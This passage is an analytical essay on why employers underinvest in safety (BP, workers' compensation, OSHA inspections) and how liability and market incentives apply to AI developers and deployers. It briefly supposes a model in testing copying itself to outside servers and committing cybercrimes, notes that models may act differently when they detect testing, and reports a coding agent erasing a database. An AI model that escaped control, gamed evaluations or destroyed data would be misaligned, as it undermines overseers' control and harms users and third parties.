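Injuries rose less where unions were stronger and where companies did more business with the government, which often requires bidders to have a decent safety record. They also rose less where a company's insurance premiums depended more on its own claims. This suggests that managers under pressure weigh the cost of injuries and take fewer risks when that cost is higher. Bugra Ozel says in Magelssen (2017), *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says*, that managers have to decide what is best for investors, and "sometimes they might decide to risk injuries."

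*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports that companies followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, especially if their internal oversight is weak. Managers at these companies are also more likely to discuss safety when they present their results. The damage seems to come from having to reach a particular number by a particular date, rather than from analysts' attention itself.

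### Rare disasters

A manager who neglects everyday injuries will see them in next year's figures, but neglecting the risk of an explosion may not show up there. Hopkins's point that safety has to benefit the people making the decisions therefore matters most for major accidents.

One of his cases was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The accident killed 193 people. Captains had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, but the company had not installed them. Managers were also pressing crews to leave port promptly. They could see a late departure the same day, but on almost every voyage the missing lights made no difference.

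*Professor Andrew Hopkins' Working Papers* draws a parallel with the 2008 financial crisis. Many people in finance profited from risky behaviour for years before it led to catastrophe, and they had no personal reason to stop while it was still profitable.

Two disasters at the British oil company BP tested Hopkins's argument. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

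The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found that BP had sought budget cuts of 25% at its refineries in 1999 and again for 2005, although much of the Texas City plant was in disrepair. BP had also passed up a cheap opportunity to connect the stack to a flare, which would have burned off the escaping vapour. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the board also found that a worn valve was not replaced because of pressure to cut costs.

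The refinery's injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history and far below the industry average, so the plant appeared to be doing well. But injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains, which have little to do with whether a tower is about to overflow. The unit's history was a better warning, because flammable material had escaped from the same stack several times before.

*Learning from failure* (Quinlan, 2021), a lecture on fatal accidents at work, argues that injury and compensation records are of little value for rare, severe events. Companies need other measures for these events, such as the number of leaks or how often an alarm fails. AI developers face a similar problem. A company might halve the number of harmful answers its chatbot gives without changing the chance of a catastrophe.

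The second disaster was on Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP had hired from Transocean to drill a well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, executives from both companies were visiting the rig, partly to celebrate seven years without an injury that cost anyone a day's work. That evening the well blew out. The explosion killed 11 people, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Transocean later told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, judging by its injury statistics.

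The well was weeks behind schedule, and each extra day cost BP about $1 million. A commission appointed by President Obama found that many of the decisions that increased the risk of a blowout also saved time and money. By 2018, BP estimated that the disaster had cost it about $65 billion in total. BP therefore had a strong financial interest in preventing the blowout but still did not take enough care.

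A rough calculation suggests that employers underspend because they can't tell which precautions are worth the money. Suppose that skipping a test on a drilling rig saves a day, worth $1 million. If that raises the chance of a $65 billion disaster by 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $650,000, which is less than the saving. If it raises the chance by 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $6.5 million, which is far more than the saving. Nobody on the rig can tell these two risks apart. Even at the higher risk, a manager who skipped 100 such tests would have a 99% chance of not causing a disaster.

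More careful analysis might not have helped. Hopkins, in *How much should be spent to prevent disaster?*, criticises the cost–benefit calculations that operators of nuclear and chemical plants make for rare catastrophes. One difficulty is estimating what the disaster would cost. It seems unlikely that anyone at BP would have put the cost at $65 billion before 2010.

BP's experience at Texas City did not prevent the second disaster either, although the company had set aside $1.6 billion to compensate the victims. Its reforms had focused on refineries and did less to change how it drilled wells. After paying a huge bill for one accident, a company may learn to avoid repeating it without becoming more careful in general.

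The BP cases show that the prospect of a large loss is not enough to guarantee that a company will be careful, even when the company itself ends up paying. But two disasters at one company can't show how common this problem is. Many firms cut budgets and never have an explosion, and an investigator looking back from any disaster is likely to find a decision that saved money.

Believing that safety pays can even make danger harder to see, because managers who are sure that safety and output don't conflict may not look for conflicts. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Grosvenor Fire Case Study* (2023) discusses Hopkins's research on a 2020 explosion at an Australian coal mine owned by Anglo American. Senior managers there believed that safety and productivity went together, and that they never sacrificed one for the other. The official inquiry found that the mine had repeatedly produced coal faster than its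 drainage system could remove the methane that mining released.

### Savings that managers overlook

Managers may also miss savings that would come to their own firm, which is the simpler answer to Dorman's question. The best-known example is the aluminium company Alcoa, which David Michaels, a former head of OSHA, describes in MIT Sloan Management Review (2024). Paul O'Neill, who became chief executive in 1987, set a goal of zero injuries at all 342 sites. To eliminate injuries, managers had to understand their production processes and control them tightly. According to Michaels, costs then fell, quality and productivity improved, and earnings per share rose by more than 600%.

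Studying injuries plausibly taught Alcoa's managers how to make aluminium better. But much else happened during O'Neill's time there, including the purchase of two large competitors, so it is impossible to tell how much of the company's growth came from safety. Alcoa's story, like OSHA's success stories, is also well known because the company did well.

Managers could easily miss such savings because, as Cohn and Wardlaw point out, most companies don't track what they spend on safety. A training course appears in one budget, a new machine in another, and the time lost to an injury in none. The trucking companies that kept hiring novices may have missed a saving this way.

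Overlooked savings can't fully explain why employers spend too little on prevention. Caskey and Ozel found that companies straining to meet an earnings forecast hurt fewer workers in places where injuries are more expensive, which would be hard to explain if managers simply didn't know what injuries cost. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, presents their findings as a counterpoint to the business case for safety, which it calls "often-cited but less frequently followed".

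Managers are most likely to overlook savings where injuries are frequent and the changes that prevent them also improve production, as at Alcoa. Better accounting and a few good examples could persuade employers to act there. These would help much less when a worker's disease will take 30 years to appear, because an employer who counted the costs correctly would find that others bear most of them.

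## What raised workplace safety when profit did not

In 1900, a worker's death usually cost an American employer very little. The family had to show that the employer had been negligent. Even then, the employer owed nothing if the worker had known of the danger when he took the job or had been partly to blame, or if a fellow worker had caused the accident. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* cites surveys from the time in which only about half of fatal accidents led to any payment, and the average was about half a year's pay. U.S. Steel had a one in five chance of having to pay for a death, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Progressive Era Investigations*.

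Aldrich argues that American industry developed dangerous methods partly because accidents cost companies little. Between 1900 and 1904, 3.53 of every thousand American soft-coal miners died at work each year, compared with 1.28 of every thousand British miners. Some of the difference was due to geology, since American coal lay near the surface, where companies could extract it cheaply by methods that left miners working in separate rooms with little supervision. But the companies also had little reason to look for safer methods.

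### Making employers pay for every injury

In 1908, Congress restricted the defences that railways could use against injured workers, and the cost of a death to a railway rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000. Between 1911 and 1921, more than 40 states passed workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, calculate that before these laws, the family of a worker killed on the job received about half a year's earnings on average, counting the many families who got nothing. Under the new laws, most states awarded between two and eight years' earnings. Payments for injuries of all kinds rose by 75% to 200%.

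Large companies suddenly became interested in safety. They put guards on machines, set up safety departments and, in 1913, founded the National Safety Council to share information. In the steel industry, injuries fell from 44.1 per million hours worked in 1910–13 to 11.7 in 1937–39, and the death rate fell by about two thirds. Aldrich credits the higher cost of accidents with starting this decline, but other changes helped. Electric power improved factory lighting and removed some dangerous machinery, and lower staff turnover meant fewer inexperienced workers.

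The states adopted their laws in different years, which allows a better test. Fishback and Kantor describe a study by the economist James Chelius, who examined deaths from machinery in 26 states between 1900 and 1940 and found that compensation laws reduced them. When David Buffum reanalysed the data with more control variables, he got the same result using Chelius's method, but other methods gave smaller effects that could have been due to chance.

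Compensation laws seem to have increased deaths in coal mining. Fishback studied 23 coal-mining states from 1903 to 1930 and found that a compensation law was associated with a 28% higher death rate, after allowing for differences in coal prices, machinery and safety rules. Buffum estimated 19%. Better reporting may explain part of the increase, but deaths were harder to conceal than injuries even before the laws.

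Fishback and Kantor think the difference depended on who could prevent an accident cheaply. Coal companies paid many miners by the ton, so a miner could earn more by finishing loading a car before he propped up the roof. Once he could count on compensation for an injury, he had less reason to stop and set the props. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will pay for the loss. (Compensation was no use to a dead miner, but most roof falls only injured people.)

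To prevent these accidents, a mining company would have needed many more supervisors. A supervisor could take a whole day to visit sixty miners, whereas a factory foreman could probably see sixty workers in two hours. A factory could also put a guard over a blade, and the guard needed no supervision. Mine owners found it cheaper to let the accidents happen and pay the compensation.

Fishback and Kantor conclude that miners were certainly no worse off, because they had chosen higher earnings over safety. That conclusion seems too confident because it assumes that miners judged the danger correctly.

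The coal mines show that making a firm pay more for accidents leads to more prevention only if some prevention costs less than the compensation it would save. Suppose a supervisor costs a mine $1,000 a year and would prevent accidents that cost it $300 in compensation. If a new law doubles the compensation to $600, the mine still won't hire the supervisor.

Employers also recovered part of the cost of the laws by paying non-union workers less. This did not necessarily weaken the incentive to prevent accidents, since an employer with fewer injuries still paid less compensation.

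### Insurance premiums that follow claims

If every firm in an industry paid the same rate for workers' compensation insurance, a firm that prevented an injury would save nothing on its premium. Insurers therefore use experience rating, which sets a firm's premium partly by its own record of claims. A simplified version, leaving out the insurer's expenses and profit, is:

premium = (1 − w) × average claims + w × the firm's own claims

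Here "average claims" means what a typical firm of the same size and industry would claim, and w is the weight the insurer gives the firm's own record. This weight is greater for larger firms. The table below uses invented figures for a large firm and a small one that both start with average claims. Each then spends money on prevention, which cuts its claims by 20%.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
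|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Weight on own record (w) | 80% | 5% |
| Yearly cost of prevention | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Claims avoided | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| Saving on premium | $160,000 | $100 |
| Benefit per dollar, from premium alone | 1.60 | 0.10 |

In both cases, prevention avoids two dollars of claims for every dollar spent. The large firm gets most of this back and should go ahead. The small firm gets back 10 cents per dollar, so it would need some other reason to spend the money.

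Insurers have good reason to give a small firm's record so little weight, because its claims from year to year are mostly luck. A firm that averages $10,000 a year in claims may have none for several years and then one for $50,000. If its premium followed its claims closely, the firm would hardly be insured.

The best-known estimate of the effect on deaths is from Moore and Viscusi's *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989). They combined a 1982 household survey with federal data on workplace deaths, and estimated that death rates would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation. In their view, the safety incentive that premiums give employers outweighs any moral hazard among workers.

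The estimate covers the whole compensation system, not experience rating alone. It is also an extrapolation, because Moore and Viscusi had no recent example of a state without workers' compensation. The last state adopted it in 1948, according to Fishback. Still, experience rating plausibly explains much of the effect, because higher benefits give an employer little reason to prevent injuries unless its costs depend on its own injury record.

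Most modern studies cited by Fishback and Kantor, however, find that higher benefits are associated with more non-fatal injuries. Workers may take less care to avoid minor injuries, or they may report more of them. The studies could not fully separate these two explanations.

Experience rating also does little to make small firms safer. Aldrich says the laws had little effect on small companies in the decades after they were passed, because those companies paid much the same premium whatever their accident rate. This matches the table, and it is a serious limitation because there are so many small firms.

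Another objection is that firms can suppress claims instead of preventing injuries. The large firm in the table saves 80 cents for every dollar its claims fall, whether it makes the work safer or persuades injured workers not to claim.

It is hard to measure how often this happens, but employers' injury records can be badly wrong. After OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled, according to Levine's testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). Those records were OSHA-required logs, not insurance claims, so they show that firms under-report injuries but not that experience rating is the cause. Missing data is still a problem, according to *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and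 Mine Emergency Readiness* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026).

Deaths are the hardest injuries to hide, which makes Moore and Viscusi's estimate more credible than one based on minor claims would be.

Insurers can base premiums on inspections as well as claims. In the early years of workers' compensation, some insurers compared coal mines with an ideal mine and charged less to those they judged safer. Mining companies lowered their premiums by adding first-aid teams and safety training, but miners kept dying in roof falls. Insurers of AI firms could make a similar mistake by giving discounts for whichever safeguards are easiest to check.

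### Random inspections in California

Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has just been hurt there, so a later fall in injuries proves little, as with the food distributor in Houston. California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006 by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) used these inspections in a *Science* study with the same title as Levine's testimony. They matched each of 409 randomly inspected single-site firms with at least ten employees to an uninspected firm in the same industry and part of California. If there were several possible matches, they chose the one closest in size. They then compared how the two groups changed over time.

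The researchers measured injuries using compensation claims rather than the firms' own logs. Inspectors often tell firms to keep better logs, which can make injuries appear to rise after an inspection.

After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of claims fell by 26% relative to the comparison firms. The reduction in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. Michael Toffel told Blanding (2012, *OSHA Inspections*) that he had expected the improvement to come mainly from either major accidents or minor injuries, but both had fallen.

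The researchers also looked for signs that inspections had harmed the firms:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Total payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

None of these effects was statistically significant. About 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could also be due to chance. Credit ratings hardly changed.

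The study was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn the firms and had to build their own comparison group. In a review, the U.S. Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence as moderate, though it noted that the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) strengthens the case with evidence from a federal OSHA programme that randomly allocated some of its inspections. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections were likely to prevent the most.

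### Did inspections save employers money?

People often cite the California study as proof that safety pays. Blanding writes that people who say OSHA's rules cost businesses money "have it completely wrong" and that the rules save money. This would mean the firms had been missing profitable ways to prevent injuries until an inspector pointed them out. That is plausible for some of them, since managers in small firms may know little about safety and have nobody assigned to look for hazards.

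The other reading is that complying cost money but the study could not detect it. The researchers tracked sales, payroll, employment, survival and credit ratings, but not what firms spent on compliance. Levine's figures imply an average payroll of roughly $2.3 million a year. For a firm of that size, spending $20,000 a year on new guards and training would add up to less than 1% of payroll, probably too little to show up in any of the results.

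That $20,000 would be enough to offset the savings in claims. Compensation claims at these firms averaged $25,253 a year, so a 26% reduction saves about $6,600 a year, or $33,000 over five years. Levine estimates a larger saving of $98,000 to $197,000 for employers and their insurers, but most of it comes from assuming that each dollar of claims brings another two to five dollars of indirect costs. That assumption is based on a Liberty Mutual survey of executives.

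The firms would not even have received the whole $6,600. Blanding acknowledges that the savings go first to insurers, and expects them to reach employers later through lower premiums. But these firms averaged 34 employees, so their premiums probably depended only slightly on their own claims, and much of the saving would have been shared with other employers in the insurance pool.

This suggests a third explanation, that the improvements were worth making but mostly benefited other people. Levine roughly estimates that each inspection saved $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years, including the workers' own losses. That is about seven times the saving in claims.

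The study is stronger evidence for inspections than for the business case for safety. Inspections prevented injuries without doing any large, visible harm to firms. But the study does not show that the firms profited from their own safety spending, and it cannot be used to estimate how many would have.

Fines are unlikely to explain much of the improvement at workplaces that inspectors have not visited. Johnson (2017), in an early draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, reports that OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of workplaces in 2016, and that the average federal inspection between 2009 and 2013 led to about $4,600 in penalties. These figures imply an expected fine of less than $50 a year for an average workplace. Inflation is now reducing the real value of that fine, because federal OSHA did not make its usual adjustment to penalties in 2026 (*Hawaii OSHA Keeps Penalty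 Levels Unchanged for 2026*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2026).

### Publicising violations

In 2009, OSHA found a cheap way to make its inspections more effective. It began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty above $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the others. It sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications, where managers of similar workplaces nearby were likely to see them.

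The published version of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used the cutoff to measure the effect. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but is more likely to be the subject of a press release. Johnson therefore compared what happened at other workplaces near those fined just above the cutoff and near those fined just below it. OSHA hadn't announced the cutoff, so employers had no obvious way to keep their penalties just under it. Johnson also found no sign that inspectors were adjusting penalties to fall on one side.

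After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Serious accidents of the kind that trigger an inspection also fell. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* explains the figure of 210 inspections. In the three years after a press release, OSHA typically carried out about 311 inspections in the same industry within 50 kilometres. Those inspections found about 30% fewer violations than they otherwise would have. An earlier study found that an ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. Multiplying 311 by 30/48 gives about 194, and the published 210 presumably uses more precise numbers.

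The figure therefore depends heavily on how far the effect spreads and how much an ordinary inspection achieves. Johnson's 2017 draft gave a conservative estimate of 40 or more. The comparison may also understate what inspections achieve, because the 48% counts only the effect on the inspected workplace, and word of an inspection may spread to neighbours too. OSHA cannot replace inspections with press releases, since each release depends on an inspection that found serious violations.

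Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many factors affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with a fall in injuries. Comparing workplaces with fines just above and just below the cutoff for a press release largely answers this objection. Foulke made a stronger point when he said that the policy missed employers with many small violations, because their fines might never reach the cutoff.

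Publicity seems to have worked by giving workers more leverage. Johnson found large improvements in areas where unions were strong and none where they were weak, though the workplaces that improved were not necessarily unionised. A news story does an employer little harm unless someone who reads it can demand higher pay, organise or leave. The same would apply to rules that make AI firms disclose safety failures.

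The policy's success did not save it. According to Safety+Health, the Trump administration discontinued it.

### Which tool worked on which hazard

Higher compensation improved safety most around machinery in large factories, where accidents were frequent, the employer could prevent them cheaply, and its insurance costs reflected its accident record. It did little to improve safety at small firms, and it may have increased deaths in coal mining. Inspections are a better way to reach small firms because an inspector can order a hazard fixed even if fixing it would save the owner no money. But most workplaces will not see an inspector for years.

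When one piece of equipment can remove a hazard, a government can simply require it. American railway workers used to step between moving wagons to couple them by hand. Automatic couplers and better brakes made the work safer and more productive. Railways began installing them after 1888, and Congress made them compulsory in 1893. Between 1889 and 1901, the yearly death rate from coupling accidents among train crews fell from 1.73 to 0.78 per thousand. The equipment was already spreading, so the law probably sped up its adoption rather than causing all of it. Aldrich says that many later railway rules achieved less because they dealt with smaller risks.

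None of these tools did much about diseases that appear decades after exposure. Compensation laws originally covered accidents. California added occupational diseases in 1915, but it took until the 1980s for every state to provide some coverage for them.

Premiums based on past claims also do little to prevent rare disasters, because past claims don't predict them, just as the low injury rate at Texas City didn't predict the disaster there. Public research did more. Congress set up the Bureau of Mines in 1910 to study how to prevent explosions, and its discoveries made explosions less common. A single mining company would have had little reason to pay for this research, since its competitors would have benefited just as much. But the Bureau had no power to make mines use what it learned. Federal inspection of mines began only in 1941, after six explosions killed 276 men in 1940.

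## Who pays when an AI system fails

Employers seem to bear only about a fifth of the cost of work injuries, even though the victims are their own employees, who can ask for higher pay or quit. An AI company's share of the loss when its system fails could be far higher or far lower, depending mainly on who the victims are.

The people harmed when an AI system fails may have no dealings with the company that built it. Suppose a coding agent leaves a security hole in a hospital's software that criminals use to steal patients' records. The patients did not choose the agent and have probably never heard of its developer, so they cannot demand a lower price or switch to a competitor.

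One fault can also affect every user of an AI model. Lawyers distinguish manufacturing defects, such as a mouse in one bottle of soft drink, from design defects, such as the badly placed fuel tank in every Ford Pinto. Both examples come from *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010). A flaw in an AI model is like a design defect because every copy of the model has it.

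Suppose 1,000 companies each face a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. If the failures are independent, about ten companies have one each year, and the total loss is around $10 million. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and a single flaw would hit them together, the expected loss is still $10 million a year, but it now consists of a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. In most years nothing happens, and nobody learns much about the size of the risk. (Copying helps with repairs, though, since a developer that fixes the flaw can fix it for everyone.)

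Everyday AI failures are now common enough to be counted. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI-written code. But such records go out of date quickly because developers keep replacing their models, and there is almost no record for the largest accidents.

### Four kinds of AI accident

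*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) classifies accidents by who is harmed and by their size and frequency. The table gives Trout's AI example for each combination.

| | Customer harm | Third-party harm |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a model's bad advice and suffers a minor loss | A model reproduces material to which someone else owns the copyright |
| Rare and above $100 million | A coding agent that one firm bought from another puts a bug in a core technology platform, causing widespread shutdowns and delays | A model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it |

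Trout's table leaves out small, rare accidents because they matter least. It also leaves out frequent disasters, because an industry that kept causing them would probably shrink until its engineers found a solution. Nor does it cover deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a model to write malware. The victims of such crimes are usually strangers to the developer, so its incentive to protect them is much like its incentive to prevent accidents that harm third parties.

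It is often hard to separate customers from third parties. Daughety and Reinganum mention a smoker's family, who breathe the smoke at home but didn't buy the cigarettes. AI has similar cases. In April 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reported that the coding tool Cursor had erased a company's database in nine seconds. A company that loses its data this way is a customer of the toolmaker, but the people whose records were in the database may not be. In Trout's example of the faulty platform, the firm that bought the coding agent is a customer, but most of the people who suffer the delays are not. Much of the loss from a large customer accident may therefore fall on third parties.

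It can also be unclear whether an AI company caused a loss at all. In November 2026, a series of outages grounded American flights for hours and disrupted banks and Microsoft's services. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that sources on Wall Street and at the National Security Agency told Congress that the cause was a rush of software updates. The updates were meant to fix security flaws that AI had found. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that some of these fixes caused system failures.

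According to this account, no AI system malfunctioned, and it is not obvious that any developer should have paid, since finding security flaws is useful. But travellers and bank customers bore losses that would not have occurred without AI, and those losses will not appear in any AI company's financial statements.

### Why firms pay for harm to their customers

Market pressure is strongest for customer harm, because people who expect a product to hurt them will pay less for it. Daughety and Reinganum set this out in a formal model, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose an AI bookkeeping service would be worth $20 a month to a customer if it never made a mistake. Its supplier can take minimal care or extra care:

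| Per customer per month | Minimal care | Extra care |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of supplying the service | $10 | $12 |
| Expected harm to the customer | $5 | $1 |
| Most the customer will pay | $15 | $19 |
| Supplier's profit | $5 | $7 |

If extra care costs a supplier $2 and saves the customer $4, the supplier can raise its price by $4 and earn more. So it will take the extra care even if no court would make it pay for a mistake. The supplier bears all of its customers' expected loss through the price it can charge. Daughety and Reinganum show that a monopolist and a firm with many competitors would choose the same level of care, provided customers can see how careful the firm is.

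Customers react to danger, and *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives several examples. The painkiller Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla, a juice company, lost 90% of its sales in 1996 after bacteria in its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. A good safety record can also bring in money. Volvo has been able to charge a premium for its cars, apparently because of its safety record.

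These examples don't show that customers punish firms in proportion to their fault. Tylenol's market share recovered to 24% by the end of the same year, after its maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and handed out coupons. Audi's American sales fell 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own, although a government study later found that the drivers were to blame. An AI company could likewise lose customers over a frightening story while a more serious defect went unnoticed.

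Third parties have no such protection. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of fishermen harmed by an oil spill, who cannot stop buying from the oil company because they were never its customers. If all the harm in the bookkeeping example fell on strangers, a customer who did not care about them would pay $20 whatever the supplier did. The supplier would then earn $10 with minimal care and $8 with extra care.

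### When buyers cannot judge safety

Even customers get little protection if they can't tell a careful supplier from a careless one. They would pay the same price for both versions of the bookkeeping service, so the supplier would save $2 by taking minimal care. Customers who understand this will expect minimal care and pay no more than $15. The supplier also loses, because it makes a profit of $5 instead of the $7 it would make by taking extra care and charging $19. It can't get that price by promising extra care, because customers have no reason to believe the promise.

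One solution is for the supplier to prove that its product is safe. In Daughety and Reinganum's account, if proof is free and reliable, the safest firm publishes its results first, and the next safest follows to avoid being mistaken for a less safe firm. This continues until buyers take silence as a sign that a product is unsafe. If proof is expensive, only the safest firms will pay for it. Proof is harder to provide for an AI model because the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

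Polinsky and Shavell expect customers to react less when the harm is small, rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace to the product. Flaws in AI-written code can be all of these. An intruder may find a security hole two years after an agent created it. By then, several programmers and other AI tools may have changed the same code, so the customer might never find out which product caused the flaw.

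Popularity matters too, because journalists and regulators watch products more closely when many people buy them. A dangerous answer from a famous chatbot can make the news the same day, but a fault in a recruitment tool that a dozen employers use might never be reported. Polinsky and Shavell similarly expect little coverage of a faulty space heater from a small local manufacturer.

Reputation can partly make up for what buyers don't know, but Trout cites research suggesting that this works less well as competition increases. A business customer can also run its own tests. A bank could ask a chatbot 10,000 questions and count the wrong answers, but it would learn little about rare disasters. Trout therefore expects competition to lead companies to fix frequent errors that cost customers money, but not to prevent rare catastrophes, because a lower risk of catastrophe gives a company no reliable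 advantage over its rivals.

### Developers, deployers and the price of safety

When a deployer builds a developer's model into its product, either company can make the product safer. Tsoy gives the example of several competing travel agencies that all use one developer's AI model to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but in Tsoy's main analysis the developer loses nothing directly.

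The companies make their decisions in four steps:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety, for example by collecting data to train the AI model to avoid certain mistakes.
2. The developer bargains with each deployer separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The deployers decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

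At each step, the companies take into account what will happen in the later ones. A deployer's cost per unit sold is:

c = a + b/n^β

The last term, the cost of avoidable accidents, falls as the effective amount of safety data, n, grows. If b is 0.2 and β is 0.5, raising n from 100 to 400 cuts this cost from $0.02 to $0.01 per unit.

Both companies contribute to n, but the deployer's own data count for more, because they come from the situations its customers actually face. If the deployer collects k data points and the developer collects N, then:

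n = k + N^ρ

where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 of the developer's data points are worth only 100 of the deployer's.

Suppose that the developer has done that much, that each data point the deployer adds costs it $10, and that each cent off the deployer's unit cost adds $8,000 to its profit. The deployer can spend $3,000 on 300 data points, which raises n from 100 to 400 and adds $8,000 to its profit before subtracting the $3,000. It stops there because one more data point would add only the $10 it costs.

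### Who spends too much and who too little

Competing deployers tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Suppose there are five deployers like this one, and their products are fairly similar (0.5 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). The industry would make the most profit, by Tsoy's formulas, if each deployer stopped at an n of about 230 instead of 400. Deployers go further because lower costs let each one win sales from the others. Those sales are a gain for the deployer that wins them, but for the industry they are partly a transfer between companies.

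Lower costs also bring lower prices. Once the benefit to buyers is included, the best level in this example is about 420, so 400 isn't too much. If there were more deployers, or if their products were more alike, they could overshoot 420 too.

Even the figure of 420 excludes any harm to customers that the companies don't pay for. In an extension, Tsoy adds this harm and finds that the best level of safety spending rises if safety data can prevent most of it. If they can't, the best level may fall, because safety spending makes the product cheaper, which increases sales and therefore the harm that nobody can prevent.

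The developer may spend too little, because its work benefits every deployer but it collects only part of that benefit in fees. Suppose it can collect half, and each data point costs it only 12.5 cents, perhaps because it can generate data automatically. In Tsoy's model, it would then stop at 10,000 data points.

If the developer went on to collect 40,000 data points, each deployer could collect 200 fewer of its own instead of 100 fewer, saving another $1,000. The table shows why the developer doesn't do this.

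| Effect of 30,000 more data points | Whole industry | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $3,750 | $3,750 |
| Benefit | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Benefit per dollar | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The five deployers would be better off if they paid the developer to do the safety work. But each bargains on its own, and only after the developer has spent the money, so it has little reason to offer a higher fee. Tsoy finds that the developer does somewhat better, and spends more on safety, when it charges a subscription instead of a per-use fee. A per-use fee raises the deployer's cost for every sale, so the deployer reduces its output.

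In this example, the developer's extra work would save money without making the products safer. Each deployer aims for a total of 400, so it does less when the developer does more. The products would become safer only if the developer's work alone took n above 400, which would require more than 160,000 data points. The developer is more likely to do this much when there are more deployers, because it can collect fees from more companies for the same work. With enough deployers, it may do so much that they add nothing themselves.

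A developer's safety budget is a poor guide to how safe the finished products are. When the budget is small, deployers may be doing the safety work at greater expense, or nobody may be doing it.

Which of the two companies has to pay for an accident also matters less than one might expect. In another extension, Tsoy moves part of the deployers' losses to the developer. The developer raises its fees to compensate, and safety spending and profits stay the same. This result assumes that the contract also sets how much safety work the deployer will do, and that both companies have enough money to pay.

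Making AI companies pay for losses that used to fall on outsiders increases their safety spending if safety data can prevent most of those losses. But paying for the losses also makes the product less profitable, which can reduce safety spending if the data can't prevent most of them.

Tsoy expects similar results when several developers compete, if deployers find it hard to switch between them. Fees would fall, but safety spending would stay the same. This seems optimistic because the model doesn't limit how much a company can borrow or raise. Real companies do have limits, and Cohn and Wardlaw found that employers had more injuries when they were short of money. Deployers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They would then have no paid developer whose safety work they could build on, and the total amount of safety work may be lower.

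### What the model leaves out

Tsoy's results are theoretical, and no one has yet compared them with what real developers and deployers spend. They also depend on deployers knowing how safe the developer's model is. If deployers can't judge this, they won't pay more for a safer model, and the developer is in the same position as the bookkeeping supplier whose customers can't see how careful it is. The developer would then probably spend even less on safety than Tsoy's formulas suggest.

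The cost of accidents in the formula includes only what companies lose, for example through fines or damage to their reputation. If deployers bear only a fifth of the total loss, roughly the share that employers bear for work injuries, the true value of b is 1 instead of 0.2. A deployer that had to pay for the whole loss would aim for an n of about 1,170, almost three times as high. Competition may push deployers to spend more than their industry would like, but it does not make them take other people's losses into account.

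Tsoy also assumes that the deployers are alike. But a large, well-known travel agency has more to lose from a bad chatbot than a new one that could close and reopen under another name. Allowing for such differences makes the developer's decision harder to calculate, though Tsoy expects the general pattern to hold. Tsoy also assumes that AI doesn't let one deployer drive the others out of business, which may not be true in industries that AI is changing quickly.

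Another assumption is that additional safety data never make a model less useful. This may be reasonable for training that stops a chatbot from giving bad legal advice, but it is less reasonable for safeguards that block legitimate requests or delay a product, because these can reduce sales.

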